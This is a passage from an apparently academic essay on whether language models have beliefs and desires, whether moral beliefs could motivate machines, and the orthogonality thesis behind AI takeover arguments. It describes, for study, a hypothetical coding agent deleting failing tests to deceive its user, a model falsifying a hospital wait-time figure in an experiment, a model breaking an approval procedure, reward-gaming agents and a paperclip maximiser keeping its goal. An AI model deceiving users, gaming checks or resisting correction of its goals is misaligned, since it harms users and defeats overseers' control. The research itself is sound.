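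A defender of the rankings could say that the models did not believe in the sponsor, or did not think that extra effort would help them win. Harmful causes did have an effect, so the models were probably not completely indifferent to the sponsor, but the second explanation remains possible. Still, on Smith's account a desire disposes its owner to bring something about, and Zhou and Ackerman found no such disposition. Graders may also have rewarded a model for the answers "A" and "B" without any of the outcomes coming about. On Millikan's account, training would then have selected the underlying states for producing approved answers rather than the outcomes.

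### Inferring costs from decisions

Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from its decisions under uncertainty. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely a patient was to have a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then calculated which penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals best explained the decisions. Combined with the reported probabilities, these penalties matched 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The penalties that the models reported using matched only 24 to 60 per cent.

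Yamin and colleagues then tried to change the costs and the probabilities separately. When they told a model which costs to use, they could partly predict the improvement by changing the costs and keeping the reported probabilities fixed, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual improvement. When they told it the true probabilities instead, predictions that kept the inferred costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26. The predictions worked only if the costs could change too, because models given an explicit probability acted as if deferring had become more costly. On a dispositional reading, these models have something like a separate preference, but new information about the facts can change it.

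All this assumes that the reported probability is the model's belief. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post by Jessica, describes a speaker who retreats from "beliefs" to "pseudo-probability vectors" as the audience objects to each term. The speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how they are asked, and don't always explain their decisions. This is a fair reply to someone who only dislikes the word "belief", but it doesn't help if the reported probability plays no part in the model's decision.

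Suppose a model diagnoses a disease once its reported probability reaches 0.3. If it acts on that number, it treats a missed case as $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability it really acts on at that point is 0.6, it treats a missed case as only 0.67 times as bad. Someone who is wrong about the model's belief will therefore also be wrong about its desire. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a similar problem in games, where different assumptions about the other player change the value of an action even if preferences stay the same.

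*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test reported beliefs without assuming how much each kind of error matters. If a model's reported probability includes everything it used to judge whether a patient is ill, also knowing its decision should not help predict the illness. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision added information, though fairly little for the strongest models. Including it reduced the average prediction error by about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. A higher reported risk also usually moved decisions in the expected direction. Passing such tests would not prove that the reports match the model's beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

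A belief should also stay the same when only the stakes change. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this in six small post-trained models (*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, 2026). One case concerned a student who had failed every course. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support if it thinks the chance of dropping out is above 9 per cent. When the models answered without written reasoning, adding such penalties shifted their reported probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer.

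The researchers then trained the models on examples that kept the original probability and chose the action with the lower expected cost. The shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, and far fewer decisions contradicted the stated probability, though errors remained common when the costs came in a form the models had not seen in training. The training was supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples and used no reward. A model can therefore learn by imitation to keep probabilities and payoffs separate, and it learns to apply whatever payoffs the user types in.

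## Could a machine's moral beliefs move it to act?

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete failing tests. It works out that this would deceive the user, and that deceiving her would be wrong. If Humeans are right, this belief won't stop the agent unless it also wants to avoid doing wrong. A machine could then know every moral truth without acting on any of them. Several writers on AI have drawn this conclusion, which is part of a well-known argument for fearing very intelligent machines.

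### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

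One objection is that great intelligence would bring true moral beliefs, and that these would bring good motives. The Humean theory blocks the step from beliefs to motives, so Bostrom thinks it supports his thesis. But he says the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, for any of three reasons:

- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
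- High intelligence might not bring the particular beliefs that motivate.
- An intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, yet its builders could still direct it at any goal.

The appeal to overriding desires works only if desires can outweigh the motivation that moral beliefs provide. If the belief that killing is wrong always outweighed every other motive, a machine that held it would not kill to make paperclips, however strongly it desired them. Few anti-Humeans claim that moral beliefs always motivate this strongly, since people often do what they believe is wrong.

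The suggestion that a machine might lack the motivating beliefs is harder to assess. Bostrom says that an agent could be superb at planning but lack some ability needed to grasp moral facts fully. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum post, replies that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence. Whether a machine could lack these beliefs depends largely on how people come to know moral truths. If people use the same abilities as in science, a machine that mastered science but failed to grasp moral truths would have a very strange gap.

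### Hume, Kant and very intelligent machines

In 2010 David Chalmers contrasted two views of how values relate to reason. On Hume's view, a system can have arbitrary values no matter how intelligent and rational it is. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational agent would also be fully moral.

The two views predict different outcomes if machines design ever more intelligent successors. On the Humean view, the last machines in the series will value whatever their predecessors managed to pass on. If they value scientific progress but are indifferent to people, we can't expect people to survive in the long run. On the Kantian view, a later machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational, and machines would become more moral as they became more intelligent. That might produce better values, but designers would find it harder to settle a machine's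 values in advance.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He noted that Kant's "rationality" may already include morality, in which case a machine could be highly intelligent without being rational in that sense. According to a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post, Kantian reasons would affect only agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a machine might be extremely good at getting its way without being such an agent.

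*Against Coercion* (2026) takes a more Kantian position. It argues that if moral values are objective and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. People often knowingly break moral laws, so the paper needs a further reason to expect a machine to follow them more reliably.

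### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attack the use of the thesis in arguments that AI could wipe out humanity. The standard argument has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that no single reading makes both true. The premise about control is true only if the word refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them. The premise about goals requires the word to refer to instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a given end.

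A chess program has instrumental intelligence but knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply, its opponents and the risk of someone switching it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider all this wouldn't also consider whether winning is worth it. In their example of a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo, defenders of the standard argument expect the program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

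Their objection works against anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine couldn't think about ethics. But defenders of the orthogonality thesis can say that it would think about ethics and not care. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips could therefore still write excellent ethics papers.

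Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes what might happen if a paperclip-making machine reflected on its goal. The only standard it has for judging whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. It might switch to preserving ecosystems if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and promised $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agreed, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips.

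Müller and Cannon consider whether an agent could have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that it is unclear whether this is possible, and also unclear whether a superintelligence without any motivation is possible or would be dangerous. The first doubt raises the dispute between Humeans and anti-Humeans again, so Müller and Cannon can't rely on it without arguing for the anti-Humean side. The second doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, which is highly motivated, though not by morality.

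Häggström admits his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a final goal can survive reflection. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if it were true, people might not be safe. If pleasure were the only good, a moral machine might replace human beings with matter arranged to produce more pleasure.

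Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that a machine's goal might drift as it reflects until it settles at one of several end points. The orthogonality thesis allows nearly every goal as an end point, while the Tall Order allows only one. If there were a few, designers would have to start the machine with a goal close to a good one.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily bring motivation or reasons to act. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

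Dung also argues that even strong internalism offers no protection against dangerous machines. Strong internalists say that someone who calls killing wrong but has no motive against it isn't making a genuine moral judgement. They can say the same about a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't protect anyone. Dung's argument works against internalists who are only describing what counts as a moral judgement. McDowell makes the stronger claim that an unmoved person fails to see the situation fully. On his view, a machine that saw the situation fully would be moved, but he would have to explain what the paperclip maker misses, just as he does for the confidence trickster at the party.

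### Reasoning about final goals

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) gives the most detailed argument that a very intelligent machine would tend to become ethical. He begins by arguing that goals are difficult to specify. An instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because no paper is left. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

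It is hard to see how a machine's moral beliefs could move it to act. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal. If it changes its goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and returns to it in *Machines learning values* (2020) as a problem for anyone who hopes to teach machines human values.

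He answers that the machine can aim for coherence among its beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of its goal. Coherence is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to reason like this when they work out what they really want.

Petersen then argues that coherence extends over time. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom says that such a man might be irrational but still highly intelligent. Petersen replies with Sharon Street's version, in which Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems to fail at planning, which is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence.

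A machine that plans coherently must therefore cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy itself and split, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and descendants with the same goal. The machine's designers stand in a similar relation to it, since they made it to carry out their goals. So it should ask why they wanted paperclips, and would conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's. Petersen suggests that finding a coherent goal in light of everyone's goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

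The argument is most convincing about the designers, since a machine that is unsure what "paperclip" means has good reason to find out what they had in mind. The step from learning other people's goals to adopting them is much weaker. A detective may need to know what the shopper wants in order to predict what he will buy, but doesn't have to want it too. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, and mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as maximising the number of objects with an exact shape and composition. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

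Dung offers some evidence that the exception matters. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including a pointless one. Some video-game programs learn to circle forever because that earns points. It is still unclear whether every such reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

### Does the Humean theory entail orthogonality?

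*General purpose intelligence*, another defence of orthogonality, calls the thesis a narrower analogue of Hume's separation of reason from morality. But the Humean theory does not entail the orthogonality thesis, because the theory leaves open whether every desire can accompany every level of intelligence.

A machine with no interest in finding things out might never learn much. Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. A Humean could accept both claims and say that intelligent machines will have certain desires in addition to their beliefs. On Smith's version of the theory, beliefs about what is rational can create new desires, so a machine that knew a great deal might come to have good desires. Sinhababu's thesis about reasoning rules this out, but he applies it only to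 human beings. Deriving orthogonality from Humean psychology would require showing that his thesis also holds for machines and that high intelligence requires no particular final desire.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so the existence of besires would not refute it either. If kind people have states that both represent someone's need and move them to help, that shows only that some minds work this way. To refute the thesis, an anti-Humean would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent must have such states, and that these states must be strong enough to outweigh the agent's other motives.

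Besires also need not involve morality. The robot's stored value for opening a cupboard was plausibly a besire, and an engineer could train such values on paperclips instead of prizes. A machine with only besires might be as dangerous as one with separate beliefs and desires. Lewis's proof does not settle this, because it concerns whether a rational agent's desires could be beliefs about what is good, not which desires an intelligent agent could have.

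### What training is likely to produce

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that Bostrom's arguments show at most that a hostile superintelligence is possible, and objects to using them as evidence that one is likely. Bostrom himself says that his orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility.

Recent criticism of orthogonality is mostly about how likely intelligence and values are to be separate, even when it is presented as a case against orthogonality itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. They are not separate in evolved creatures, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a reason to expect many actual minds to combine the two, but it doesn't prove that all minds must.

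*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI models on decisions that machines face in science fiction, concludes that progress towards general intelligence naturally brings common sense and makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. However, good answers to such questions are evidence of moral judgement, which the orthogonality thesis allows. Large models also have similar preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, so it is weak evidence that intelligence itself leads to one set of values. Intuition is not a reliable guide here either, since *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people tend to infer moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

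*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to the question because it compares models' moral judgements with their choices. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency wait was 38 minutes, and reporting less than 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. When the small open model OLMo-3 was asked which option Dana should choose, its answer was consistently to enter the true figure. But when it was told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

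In 19 per cent of the scenarios selected because the model was at least sometimes tempted, it usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with 10 per cent when there was no incentive. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance, but it was clear on a more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities. The model could reason before judging but had to act at once, which probably explains why it still acted against its judgement in some scenarios without an incentive.

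Reblitz-Richardson also compared two models that Meta and the research institute Ai2 built from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Incentives widened the gap between action and judgement by 2.8 percentage points in Meta's model and by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, in Ai2's. The two models shared the same pretraining, so whether a model acts on its moral judgement depends at least partly on post-training.

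Reasoning about what was at stake before acting, rather than merely restating the situation, also lowered the probability of the wrong action, by 35 percentage points in Meta's model and 8 points in OLMo-3. An anti-Humean could say that the models' moral beliefs were moving them, while a Humean could say that post-training had given them something like a desire to follow rules, and that reasoning reminded them which rule applied. In OLMo-3, just naming the rule had about a third of the effect of reasoning.

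The Humean's suggestion about rules gets some support from further scenarios in which following an approval procedure would let an absent person come to harm. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the procedure to protect that person in 54 per cent of cases when it answered immediately, but in only 25 per cent after reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson asked separately for the model's moral judgement, it matched the reasoned choice in 25 of the 31 cases that could distinguish that choice from the immediate one. Reasoning had apparently brought the model's actions into line with its judgement, though with a worse outcome for the person at risk.

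These results do not show whether the judgement moves the model by itself. A researcher could test this by looking for an internal state that she can suppress without changing the model's judgement that Dana should report 38 minutes. If suppressing that state stopped the judgement from affecting what the model did as Dana, the model would resemble Smith's depressed man, who keeps the belief but loses the motive.
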